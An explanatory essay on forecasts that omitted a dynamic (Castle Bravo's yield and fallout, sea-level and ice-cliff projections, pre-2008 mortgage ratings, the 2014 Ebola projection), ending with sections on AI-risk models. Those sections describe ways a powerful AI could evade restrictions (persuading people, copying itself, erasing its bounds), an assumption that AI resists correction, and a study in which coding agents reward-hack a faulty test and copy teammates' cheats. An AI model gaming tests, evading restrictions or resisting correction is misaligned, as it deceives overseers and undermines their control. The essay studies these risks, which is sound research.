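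The missing branches in the car study were also everyday causes of failure, which the participants already knew about. A cause missing from a professional tree may be smaller, because the analysts have already found the obvious ones, or it may disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. If five independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing, combining them with an AND gate gives a one in ten billion chance that all five fail. Adding a fire with a one in 10,000 chance of disabling them all makes the risk about a million times larger, whereas the taxi firm's estimate was off by less than a factor of two.

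An analyst could list every way a levee can break and still miss the losses that come from how people respond to its protection. Slovic and colleagues note that dams and levees make floods rarer but also encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is greater than before the dams were built.

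## Forecasts that left out a dynamic and what then happened

When a forecast fails, the outcome shows how large the error was but not what caused it. Every model leaves something out, so anyone looking back at a failure can find an omission to blame. To test whether that omission caused the error, someone has to add the missing dynamic to the model, run it again, and check whether the new forecast matches what happened.

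It also matters whether a failed projection was a forecast of what would happen or a conditional scenario, which describes what would happen if certain conditions held. When those conditions don't hold, the outcome can't directly test the scenario.

### Castle Bravo and the lithium story

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. The designers had predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006), or 6 to 7 megatons, according to *66 years ago*, an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb.

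The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). When a neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with the deuterium and releases energy. But more than half of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. A fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. Ord and colleagues give this explanation and attribute most of the explosion's energy to lithium-7.

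In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) conclude that the story is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 reactions added little to the explosion's yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, checked this with their own programs and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause may have been the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but few documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy at the time, and the reason may never be fully known.

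Seventy years after the explosion, Bates and Chadwick published a calculation that properly included the lithium reaction and showed that the designers' neglect of it had hardly mattered. People believed the lithium story because the reaction is real and the designers did treat it crudely. Physicists' estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, and one of the first papers to measure it appeared on the day of the test. Even internal Los Alamos documents repeat the explanation. But this evidence shows only that the designers neglected something, and it took the calculation to show how little that mattered.

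The other tests in the series might have raised doubts sooner. *Castle Series, 1954*, an official history (Martin and Rowland, 1982), lists each one's yield. The table compares those yields with the planners' predictions, in megatons.

| Test, in order of firing | Prediction before the series | Revised prediction | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | none | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
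| Union | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | 8 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.69 |

Only about 5% of the lithium in Union was lithium-7, yet Union also yielded about twice its original prediction. The devices differed in other ways, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests a cause that had little to do with lithium-7. The revised predictions are instructive too. Raising them brought the figures for Romeo and Union closer to the truth and made the one for Koon worse, because Koon largely failed to explode. (Yankee's two predictions aren't strictly comparable, since the planners replaced the device.)

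### The fallout forecast

Bravo became notorious more for its fallout than its yield. Radioactive debris fell on inhabited atolls and overexposed about 665 islanders. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Many accounts blame this harm on the unexpected size of the explosion.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, argue that the yield only made things worse. Before the test, the task force's scientists had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. Los Alamos replied on 18 February 1954 that the maximum was about 15 megatons, which was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum. The 6-megaton figure was therefore a forecast of the most likely yield, and the separate safety limit turned out to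 be about right. This contradicts the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which gives 8 megatons as the estimated maximum.

Kunkle and Ristvet identify a different omission in the fallout forecast. The forecasters followed debris from the mushroom cloud's stem, in the lower atmosphere, and gave too little weight to debris from its huge head, in the stratosphere. In 1956, aircraft flying through the clouds of later tests measured radiation 5 to 10 times as intense in the head as in the stem.

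Several days after the test, the task force replotted the fallout using the actual winds, which came close to a proper rerun of the forecast. Debris from the stem alone would have been dangerous only to the northwest of the inhabited atolls, so better wind data would not have corrected the forecast. The fallout that reached people came from the head of the cloud. A smaller explosion would have contaminated the same atolls, because the cloud's height and shape don't depend strongly on yield. Union's explosion was less than half as powerful as Bravo's, but its cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles across within ten minutes. Every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the atolls that Bravo's fallout had reached.

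Two other explanations are weaker. In the press release that followed, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission said that the wind had shifted. The important upper winds were within about 10 degrees of their forecast directions, which is normal forecasting error, although the error was in an unlucky direction. Others have claimed that a simple calculation would have given warning, but scientists had made one months earlier, and it showed the inhabited atolls well clear of danger. They had scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada by a factor of several thousand, and had applied data from dry desert soil to wet coral and from one pattern of winds to another.

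Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a Defense Department agency, so both had institutional reasons to defend the people who ran the test. Martin and Rowland give more weight to the unexpected yield and to winds that carried the debris farther than anticipated. Still, blaming a faulty fallout model hardly flatters the task force, and later cloud measurements support that explanation. Castle Bravo's fallout forecast is a fair example of a missing dynamic, though its yield is a poor one.

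### Sea level: an omission the forecasters announced

Ice sheets raise sea level when their surfaces melt and when their glaciers carry ice into the ocean. Computer models of the 1990s and 2000s simulated surface melting much better than glacier flow, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had to decide how to deal with that weakness.

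In its 2001 report, the IPCC judged it very unlikely that rapid changes in ice flow would speed up sea-level rise during the twenty-first century. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) was more cautious because several glaciers had since sped up, including some that had fed Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf and flowed faster after it collapsed. An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, and it can hold back the ice behind it. The ice-flow models available in 2007 changed the projected contribution from Antarctica by only about 5%, and the IPCC warned that they lacked some of the processes behind the thinning scientists were already observing.

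The main sea level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report was a rise of 18 to 59 cm between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The IPCC stated that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The range also covered several possible paths for greenhouse gas emissions, and the IPCC did not predict which one the world would follow.

The IPCC also tried to bound what it had left out. Fast-flowing ice that reaches the sea directly, or through only a small shelf, covers about 270,000 square kilometres of Antarctica. If all of it thinned by 2 metres a year, about the highest rate then observed, it would raise the sea by roughly 1.5 mm a year, or 15 cm in a century. The IPCC offered this as an indicative upper limit. Such estimates let people use a model despite a known gap, but this one assumed that thinning would not exceed the rates already observed.

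Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of past projections with satellite measurements. In 1996 the IPCC projected a most likely sea-level rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and satellites have measured about 9 cm. But the projection underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Scientists at the time knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and ice has also flowed from Greenland into the sea faster than they foresaw.

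The total was only about 1 cm too low, so the rest of the projection must have been too high by 1 cm or more, which cancelled about half of the ice-sheet error by these rounded figures. The researchers could compare the ice sheets' contribution separately from the total, which makes it unusually certain that the ice-sheet projection was at fault. Anyone who checked only the total would have found a good forecast and no sign of a missing dynamic.

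Whether the cancellation matters depends on how the projection is used. The projection was adequate, in Parker's sense, for someone building a sea wall in 1996 to last until 2025. The designer of a wall meant to last until 2100 would need the errors to keep cancelling for another 75 years, but the flow of Antarctic ice is unrelated to whatever made the other parts of the projection too high. The rate of sea-level rise has already doubled since satellite measurements began.

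### Ice cliffs: what happened when modellers added a dynamic

In 2016 DeConto and Pollard added a missing process, marine ice-cliff instability, to their model, and the projected sea-level rise increased sharply.

The idea starts with the loss of an ice shelf. Meltwater can force open cracks in the shelf until it breaks up, leaving a bare cliff where the ice sheet meets the sea. If the cliff is tall enough, its weight exceeds the strength of the ice and its face collapses. Where the bed slopes downward inland, the next cliff may be taller, so the collapse could continue without further warming.

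DeConto and Pollard estimated that under very high emissions, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by up to 1 metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2300. The 2100 figure is almost seven times the IPCC's indicative upper limit from 2007. They and their colleagues later cut these estimates to about 0.35 metres and 9 metres. All of these are scenarios that assume a particular path for emissions.

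The projections came from a single ice-sheet model with a simple rule for how fast cliffs collapse, based on a few observations of one glacier in Greenland and one in Antarctica. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) replaced that rule with one from detailed simulations of how ice bends and breaks.

| | Rule of 2016 | Revised rule |
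|---|---|---|
| Height above the sea at which cliffs begin to fail | 80 metres | 135 metres |
| Speed of collapse | Up to 10 metres a day, reached at 100 metres | About 1 metre a day at 135 metres |
| Taller cliffs | No faster than 10 metres a day | Much faster, with no maximum |

The revised rule is less severe for cliffs of moderate height but could be far more severe for very tall ones, so nobody could tell from the rule alone whether it would raise or lower the projections.

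Morlighem and colleagues therefore put it into three different ice-sheet models and applied it to Thwaites, a large glacier in West Antarctica whose ice shelf is already breaking up. In one experiment they started from conditions in 2015, removed all the floating ice at once, and ran the models for 100 years. The glacier's front stayed close to where it began. Few parts of the new cliff were taller than 135 metres, and even those collapsed at no more than 6 or 7 metres a day.

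A second experiment tested very tall cliffs. The researchers forced the glacier to retreat by 1 km a year for 50 years, into a basin where the bed lies more than 1,000 metres below sea level. They then removed the floating ice and ran the models for another 20 years. Much of the cliff was now over the limit, but the front retreated only slightly for a couple of years and then stopped.

Two protective dynamics stopped it. With the shelf gone, the glacier flowed up to 3 km a year faster. That is about 8 metres a day, so the extra flow alone could replace ice faster than the cliff in the first experiment lost it. Faster flow also stretched the ice and thinned it by 100 to 150 metres a year near the front, which lowered the cliff. The 2016 work had suggested that retreat would expose thicker ice, but that ice had thinned by the time the front reached it. The collapse would have had to be 25 times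 as fast to start an unstoppable retreat.

Using three models guards against a fault in any one of them, but not against a fault in the rule for collapsing cliffs, which all three share. Morlighem and colleagues made several pessimistic choices, such as removing the whole shelf in an instant and ignoring the floating debris that can prop up a cliff. But the rule probably understates the collapse, because the simulations behind it let the ice bend first and break afterwards, whereas real ice can do both at once. The experiments also leave out ordinary icebergs breaking away from lower cliffs, and they hold air and ocean conditions constant, so the climate does not warm further during a run.

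The experiments make one proposed route to rapid ice loss from Thwaites look much less likely this century. A separate process, marine ice-sheet instability, could still cause retreat over several centuries. In that process, the line where the glacier lifts off its bed and begins to float moves back into deeper water, increasing the flow of ice out of the glacier.

### Where the sea-level question stands in 2026

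No one has directly observed a runaway ice-cliff collapse, and the IPCC has kept the possibility apart from its main projections. The IPCC's *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* shows likely ranges as shaded bands. A separate dashed curve shows how much seas might rise under very high emissions if ice-sheet processes that scientists "cannot rule out" took hold. The IPCC has low confidence in that curve. Showing it separately at least lets readers see the uncertain dynamic without mistaking it for the central estimate.

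*Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, a September 2026 preprint by Nauels, Möller and colleagues, is the most recent comparison. It covers seven emulators, which are fast, simplified models that researchers tune to observations or to the results of larger models. Only some include the doubtful ice processes. For an emissions path often used to represent current policies, the average central estimate of sea level in 2300 is 2.08 metres above the 1995–2014 level, with a range of 0.97 to 11 metres. The top of that range is the highest upper estimate from any version, so a single pessimistic treatment of ice can set it.

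Nauels and colleagues ran the emulators once with the same climate data and once with each emulator's own climate model. The projections hardly changed, so most of the disagreement comes from how the emulators represent sea level, and Antarctica is the largest source of it. The emulators agree much better about glaciers and the expansion of warming water, but Nauels and colleagues caution that this is largely because the emulators share formulas and data for both, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

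The evidence now weighs against the most alarming ice-cliff projections for the near future, but it does not support a return to the IPCC's 2001 view that rapid changes in ice flow were very unlikely to matter this century. Anyone planning for 2300 still has to choose among models built on different assumptions about which processes exist.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Unlike the ice forecasts, which left out a physical dynamic, forecasts for American mortgage lending left out a way for thousands of separate borrowers to get into financial trouble at the same time.

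Banks pooled mortgages and sold investors claims on the payments. Investors with senior claims were paid first, so they lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave many of these claims their top grade, triple-A. That was reasonable if most defaults had separate causes, such as a divorce or a lost job, but a fall in house prices affects many borrowers at once. While prices rise, a borrower who can't pay can usually sell or refinance. When prices fall, the borrower can no longer rely on either, and forced sales push down the value of neighbouring homes.

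Suppose an investor loses money only if at least 20 of 100 mortgages default, and each has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall everywhere, and each borrower has a 32% chance of defaulting if they fall and a 2% chance if they don't. The average risk per mortgage is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), but the investor's chance of a loss is almost one in ten. An analyst who estimated the risk of each mortgage correctly but assumed the defaults were independent would underestimate the chance of a loss by a factor of about a million.

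The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in its 2011 report that one of Moody's main models had put little weight on a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The gap between forecast and outcome was largest for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged pieces of other securities, often the riskier pieces of mortgage pools. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that S&P forecast a 0.12% chance that a triple-A CDO would default within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast rate. S&P did not state that its forecast was conditional on house prices holding up.

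The omission explains part of that gap, but it is hard to say how much. Lenders had also relaxed their standards and accepted false statements of income, so each mortgage was riskier than the models assumed. The agencies earned their fees from the firms whose securities they rated, which gave them a reason not to examine those securities too closely. The models did include house prices but gave too little weight to the chance that prices would fall everywhere at once, so the error was partly a wrong number and only partly a flaw in the models' form.

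Losses were also smaller than the downgrades suggested. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked privately issued mortgage securities through the end of 2013. Those with triple-A ratings had lost 2.3% on average. That is bad for an investment sold as nearly riskless but far from a total loss, and government support for the housing market may have limited it. CDOs did much worse. This fits the explanation based on falling house prices, because a CDO made from the risky pieces of many mortgage pools is safe only if the pools don't fail together.

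### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, when an Ebola epidemic was growing quickly in West Africa, Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. The paper projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Many cases went unreported, so the researchers multiplied this figure by 2.5, which gave the 1.4 million that made headlines.

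By 18 January, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 18,800 cases in the two countries. The uncorrected projection, if read as a forecast, was about 29 times too high. Multiplying WHO's count by the same 2.5 to allow for unreported cases gives 47,000, which is still far below the projection.

Meltzer and colleagues stated that their figure of 1.4 million cases, which was not a forecast, assumed no additional interventions and no change in behaviour, such as safer burials. (Touching the bodies of the dead was a common way to catch the disease.) In the same paper, they modelled what would happen if, by late December, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that reduced the risk of infection. In that scenario, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. This was closer to what happened. By mid-January, Liberia was reporting fewer than ten confirmed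 cases a week, though Sierra Leone still had more than a hundred.

The model represented protection through the share of patients in safer settings, but someone had to set that share by hand. The model did not simulate frightened people changing their behaviour as deaths mounted. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, so this omission could greatly change a four-month forecast. New cases that double every 20 days grow 64-fold in 120 days, but only fourfold if growth stops after 40 days.

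The model's second run shows that safer care and burials could account for most of the gap, but not how much each change contributed in reality. New cases in Liberia fell before most of the treatment units that the American military built had opened, and those units treated only a few dozen patients. This points to changes in behaviour and to help that came earlier. The epidemic may also have slowed because people mostly infect relatives and neighbours, and a virus can run out of new ones to infect. Chowell and colleagues reported in 2015 that cases within individual districts had often grown more slowly than steady doubling would imply. If this happened, the 1.4 million figure might have been too high even if nobody had intervened or changed their behaviour.

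Nobody can observe the epidemic that the scenario described. Officials used the projection to argue for a rapid response, so it may even have helped to prevent that epidemic. A planner could have used the projection much as Meltzer and colleagues intended, to see the harm that delay would cause, but would have misused it by ordering hospital beds for 1.4 million patients.

### The forecasts nobody remembers

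These cases are well known because something went wrong or because experts argued about them. They show how leaving out a dynamic can do harm, but they are almost no help in estimating how often it does.

Suppose modellers publish 1,000 forecasts, and a critic could name an important-looking process that is missing from 800 of them. If 5% of those 800 and 5% of the other 200 fail badly, there are 50 bad failures, 40 of which have an omission. A historian who studied only the failures would find a missing dynamic in four out of five and might well blame it, although the omissions made no difference to the failure rate. To discover the mistake, the historian would have to look at the 950 forecasts that did not fail badly, because four out of five of those have an omission too.

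People may also be more likely to remember forecasts that understated a risk. An inquiry usually follows when a model misses a danger and people die. A model that overstates a risk because it leaves out a safeguard usually leads to an unnecessary precaution, and few people investigate a disaster that didn't happen. The Ebola projection is an exception because the projected number was so large and the date so close.

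Adequate forecasts seldom become case studies. Castle Bravo has been famous for 70 years, but few people outside the field will ever hear what Camargo found in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*. The projections agreed well with observations over 96% of the ocean's area, judged by whether the observations fell within the 90% confidence interval, though they tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from changes in the ocean's mass.

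To sample fairly, researchers would list every forecast of a certain kind from a certain period, including the dull ones, before looking up what happened. People who didn't know the results would record what each model left out and whether experts knew of the omission at the time. Otherwise, they would be judging by hindsight which omissions were important. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how large an error counts as a failure. For a conditional scenario, they would check whether its conditions had held, and rerun the model with the real conditions if they hadn't. Where a forecast failed, they would add the suspected dynamic to the model, as Bates and Chadwick did with lithium-7.

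*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten agreed with the observations, and 14 did after adjusting for assumptions about future emissions, which were often wrong. The early models were very crude, so many omissions evidently did little harm to this forecast. But global average temperature is a favourable case, since it changes slowly and its main causes were already understood. The result is therefore little evidence that omissions are harmless in models of ice sheets or mortgages.

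The Castle tests are a much smaller complete set. Four of the six explosions were much larger than predicted before the series, one was close to its prediction, and Koon produced about a tenth of the expected yield. Someone who looked only at Bravo could conclude that the designers always underestimated their bombs.

Even a perfect sample might not reveal that models understate the risk of rare disasters. For example, safety models for 100 separate plants might each leave out something crucial and put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million per year when it is really one in a thousand. After ten years of records from all 100 plants, there would still be a 37% chance that no catastrophe had happened at any of them and the models looked accurate.

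## Models and tests of AI risk

Nobody could check a model of human extinction against records afterwards, as people can with industrial plants, because nobody would be left to do it. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and Kovarik and colleagues devised the story of Alice's rocket for the question of whether it could.

### An argument about extreme goals

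Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They take no side on whether the hypothesis is true. It describes only what unlimited optimisation would do, so a reader could accept it and still believe that no real AI will ever be that powerful.

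The argument they consider has four premises:

- A1: people can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- A2: an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for materials or energy.
- A3: in the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
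- A4: restrictions on the AI's actions will fail if it is powerful enough.

They give four ways a restriction could fail, using the example of a powerful robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never thought of.

### What a model would have to contain

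Each premise sets a condition for the model, as Bob's premises did. For A1, the model can't supply the things people care about as primitives, meaning ready-made basic items. A model fails this condition if the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the labels remove the difficulty of telling the two apart. For A2, the AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in the model. For A3, some outcomes must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the captain might die in a crash doesn't meet this condition.

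For A4, the model needs at least one of four features:

- other agents, or powerful processes such as evolution, that react flexibly to what the AI does;
- a way for the AI to copy itself;
- restrictions that exist inside the model's world, where the AI could tamper with them;
- events that the AI's designer did not know were possible.

Whatever the argument, the modeller must also have tried to describe reality, as with the rocket, and the model must be solvable if it is to support a rigorous proof. A model is solvable if an outstanding team of experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. A model that nobody can solve might still be useful for experiments.

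### A grid world put through the list

AI researchers often use grid worlds, in which a simulated agent moves around a board of squares. For example, a 10-by-10 board might hold a robot, five apples and a person who stands still. The robot moves one square at a time and scores a point for each apple it collects. The programmer has barred the robot from the person's square.

| Condition | Does the grid world meet it? | Reason |
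|---|---|---|
| Human concepts are not primitives | No | "Person" is a label on one square |
| The AI can dismantle almost anything | No | The robot can remove only apples |
| Extinction is a possible outcome | No | The person never dies |
| At least one way around restrictions exists | No | The person never reacts, the robot can't copy itself, the ban is in the program and not on the board, and the programmer knows every rule |
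| The model aims at accuracy | Depends on its use | It might do for a fruit-picking robot, but not for an AI that can reshape the world |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | The robot's position and the remaining apples give at most 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 situations |

A computer can find the best route almost instantly, and the route harms nobody. The same would be true if the goal were to avoid apples or sit in a corner. The result in this grid world is therefore reassuring whether or not the argument is sound, just as the fixed-Moon model always predicts a hit.

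Repairing the model soon becomes difficult. The programmer could add a square marked "extinction", but choosing where to put it would decide the answer. If the robot could instead turn any square into any of ten materials, the board would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. The person would have to be a pattern of squares, and the programmer would have to say which patterns count as a living person, which is a small version of the difficulty in A1.

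### Could the risk be invisible to science?

Kovarik and colleagues observe that each condition seems to make a model more complicated. The real world meets all of them except solvability. If every model that meets the rest is too complicated to solve, nobody will be able to prove much about the risk. The alternative is to experiment, but that might require building increasingly powerful AI, which is what people are worried about. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods even if the danger is real.

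They offer this as a possibility, and the step from "complicated" to "unsolvable" is the weakest part of the argument. A huge number of situations doesn't rule out a proof. Alice's rocket can be at infinitely many points, yet one line of algebra shows when it will miss. Nobody has shown that every rich model of AI lacks a similar shortcut. The support so far consists of examples and Kovarik's own attempts to analyse a proposal for aligning AI. The models he could solve were either unrealistic or too simple for the problem to arise, and he couldn't solve the richer ones.

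If the thesis is right, the lack of a proof that AI is dangerous is very little evidence, if any, that it is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% probability that AI is dangerous. If there were a 20% chance that researchers would have proved the danger by now if it were real, the lack of a proof should lower the estimate to about 8.2%. If they had no chance of proving it, the estimate should stay at 10%, because there would be no proof whether or not the danger was real.

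Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the papers rarely discussed infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies, or how people and institutions might respond. The reviewers consider existential risk scenarios impossible to prove or disprove, and want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcomes to how society uses AI now.

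These omissions could lead models to overstate or understate the risk. Governments might stop a dangerous AI, but according to A4, the AI might also get around its restrictions through agents such as governments. The review shows that the papers mostly leave out such factors, but it doesn't show how including them would affect the papers' conclusions. Its search ended in September 2024 and covered only peer-reviewed work, although the debate takes place largely in blogs, books and commentaries.

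### Splitting the question into parts

Kovarik and colleagues suggest one solution, which is to split the question into independent parts, as Alice could with the rocket. Maier, Maier and David (2025) build their argument in roughly this way in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Training never produces a system that meets its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the size of the system are limited. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Maier and colleagues then turn to recent mathematics on what happens when developers optimise a proxy very strongly.

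A system's score on the proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is how well the system serves the real goal and ξ is the error in the score. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, choosing systems with higher M remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, the highest-scoring systems are increasingly those with the largest errors, and further selection can make G worse.

This can happen suddenly. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 candidate systems. For 9,990 of them, the score equals the true quality, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other ten exploit a loophole, so they score 10 but have a true quality of −10.

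| Systems the developer keeps | Share that use the loophole | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.1% | about 0 |
| Best-scoring 1,000 | 1% | 1.64 |
| Best-scoring 100 | 10% | 1.43 |
| Best-scoring 10 | 100% | −10 |

A developer who compared only the first two rows would think that stricter selection was working well.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. But the mathematical results cover only particular kinds of probability distribution, and nobody can measure the real error without a formula for what people want. Maier and colleagues also assume that capable systems will tend to protect themselves and resist correction, which they need to get from a bad proxy to a loss of human control. They cite critics, including Thorstad, who dispute that this tendency is inevitable.

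A recommendation system can change what its users like, and so change the data from which it later learns. Maier and colleagues also deliberately leave out this feedback, using a "static framework" because they find the research on it too preliminary. They expect that including it would strengthen their conclusion, but it might not, since users could also notice bad behaviour and demand changes. The feedback also makes the question harder to split, because an AI can affect the people whose preferences it is supposed to serve, whereas Alice's rocket didn't affect the Moon.

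### When a solution might come first

Leaving a dynamic out of a model can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. An essay written for a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy gives an example. It starts from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. This calculation ignores when anything happens.

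The essay's author, who had experience of modelling in health economics, turned the calculation into a race between an AI catastrophe, an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, and a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI. The probabilities and most of the dates came from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Their median answers put the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and the solution in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always come a few years too late. The essay's model drew dates at random from the answers and ran the race thousands of times, and in some runs the solution came first.

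The estimated risk of a catastrophe from an AI outside human control fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of that probability moved to other disasters, so the overall risk of disaster fell by less. The model also treats alignment as a single event that removes the whole risk, and the author admits that some survey questions were ambiguous. The result shows that letting events occur in a different order can greatly change an estimate based on the same survey, but it doesn't show that the true risk is 6.7%.

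Changing a model's structure can also raise its estimate of risk. The AI researcher Nate Soares objected in 2022 that Carlsmith's model makes catastrophe depend on a series of things going wrong, when survival might depend on a series of things going right. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 70% probability, the risk is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If avoiding one requires six things to go right, each with a 70% probability, the risk is about 88%.

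### Pathways that nobody listed

More recent quantitative work covers narrower risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed mainly on cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI. The method multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It calculates the chance of success by joining the steps of an attack with AND and OR gates, as in a fault tree.

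Modellers normally add a "leak" term to an OR gate to cover causes they haven't listed. If the listed causes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the unlisted ones have a combined probability L, all independent, the gate gives

1 − (1 − L)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, including for AND gates. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the attacker has two listed ways to get through each, with chances of 10% and 5%. Each stage then has a 14.5% chance of success, and the whole attack about 0.3%. Adding a leak at each stage, an unlisted way through with the same 5% chance as the less likely listed one, raises these figures to 18.8% and about 0.66%, which more than doubles the overall risk.

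Murray and colleagues say that dividing an attack into finer steps also "will inevitably miss" some possibilities that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for. They chose their scenarios partly by how common each had been in the past. They think this may be justified for forecasts of the next 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that time. One new kind that experts had suggested to them was an attack by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction.

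The researchers tested whether one of their expert reviewers was paying attention. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. This shows he could spot wrong numbers. To test whether he could spot structural errors, they could have deleted a step and checked whether he noticed.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published scenarios tend to cover one kind of risk and seldom cover the whole chain from hazard to harm, and that estimates often leave out how one event changes the probability of another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends modeling overlapping pathways with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how events affect each other's probabilities. These networks can account for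 a shared cause only if someone has included it.

### Testing agents one at a time

A test is also a kind of model, because it stands in for the conditions an AI will meet in use. Researchers have mostly tested AI agents in isolation, although agents now often work in teams and build on each other's work. Such tests leave out how reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent.

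Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its code pass, for example by having it return the wrong answer for that test's input. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. In most experiments, an automatic check had labelled that code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

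Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents in these teams saw whatever their teammates produced, and some problems may have made every agent more likely to cheat. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with planted records, changing one feature at a time. Part of the increase came from a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Seeing a cheat also had a large, separate effect in all three models in this experiment.

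| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in a separate test of the same kind. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when an accepted cheat was visible.

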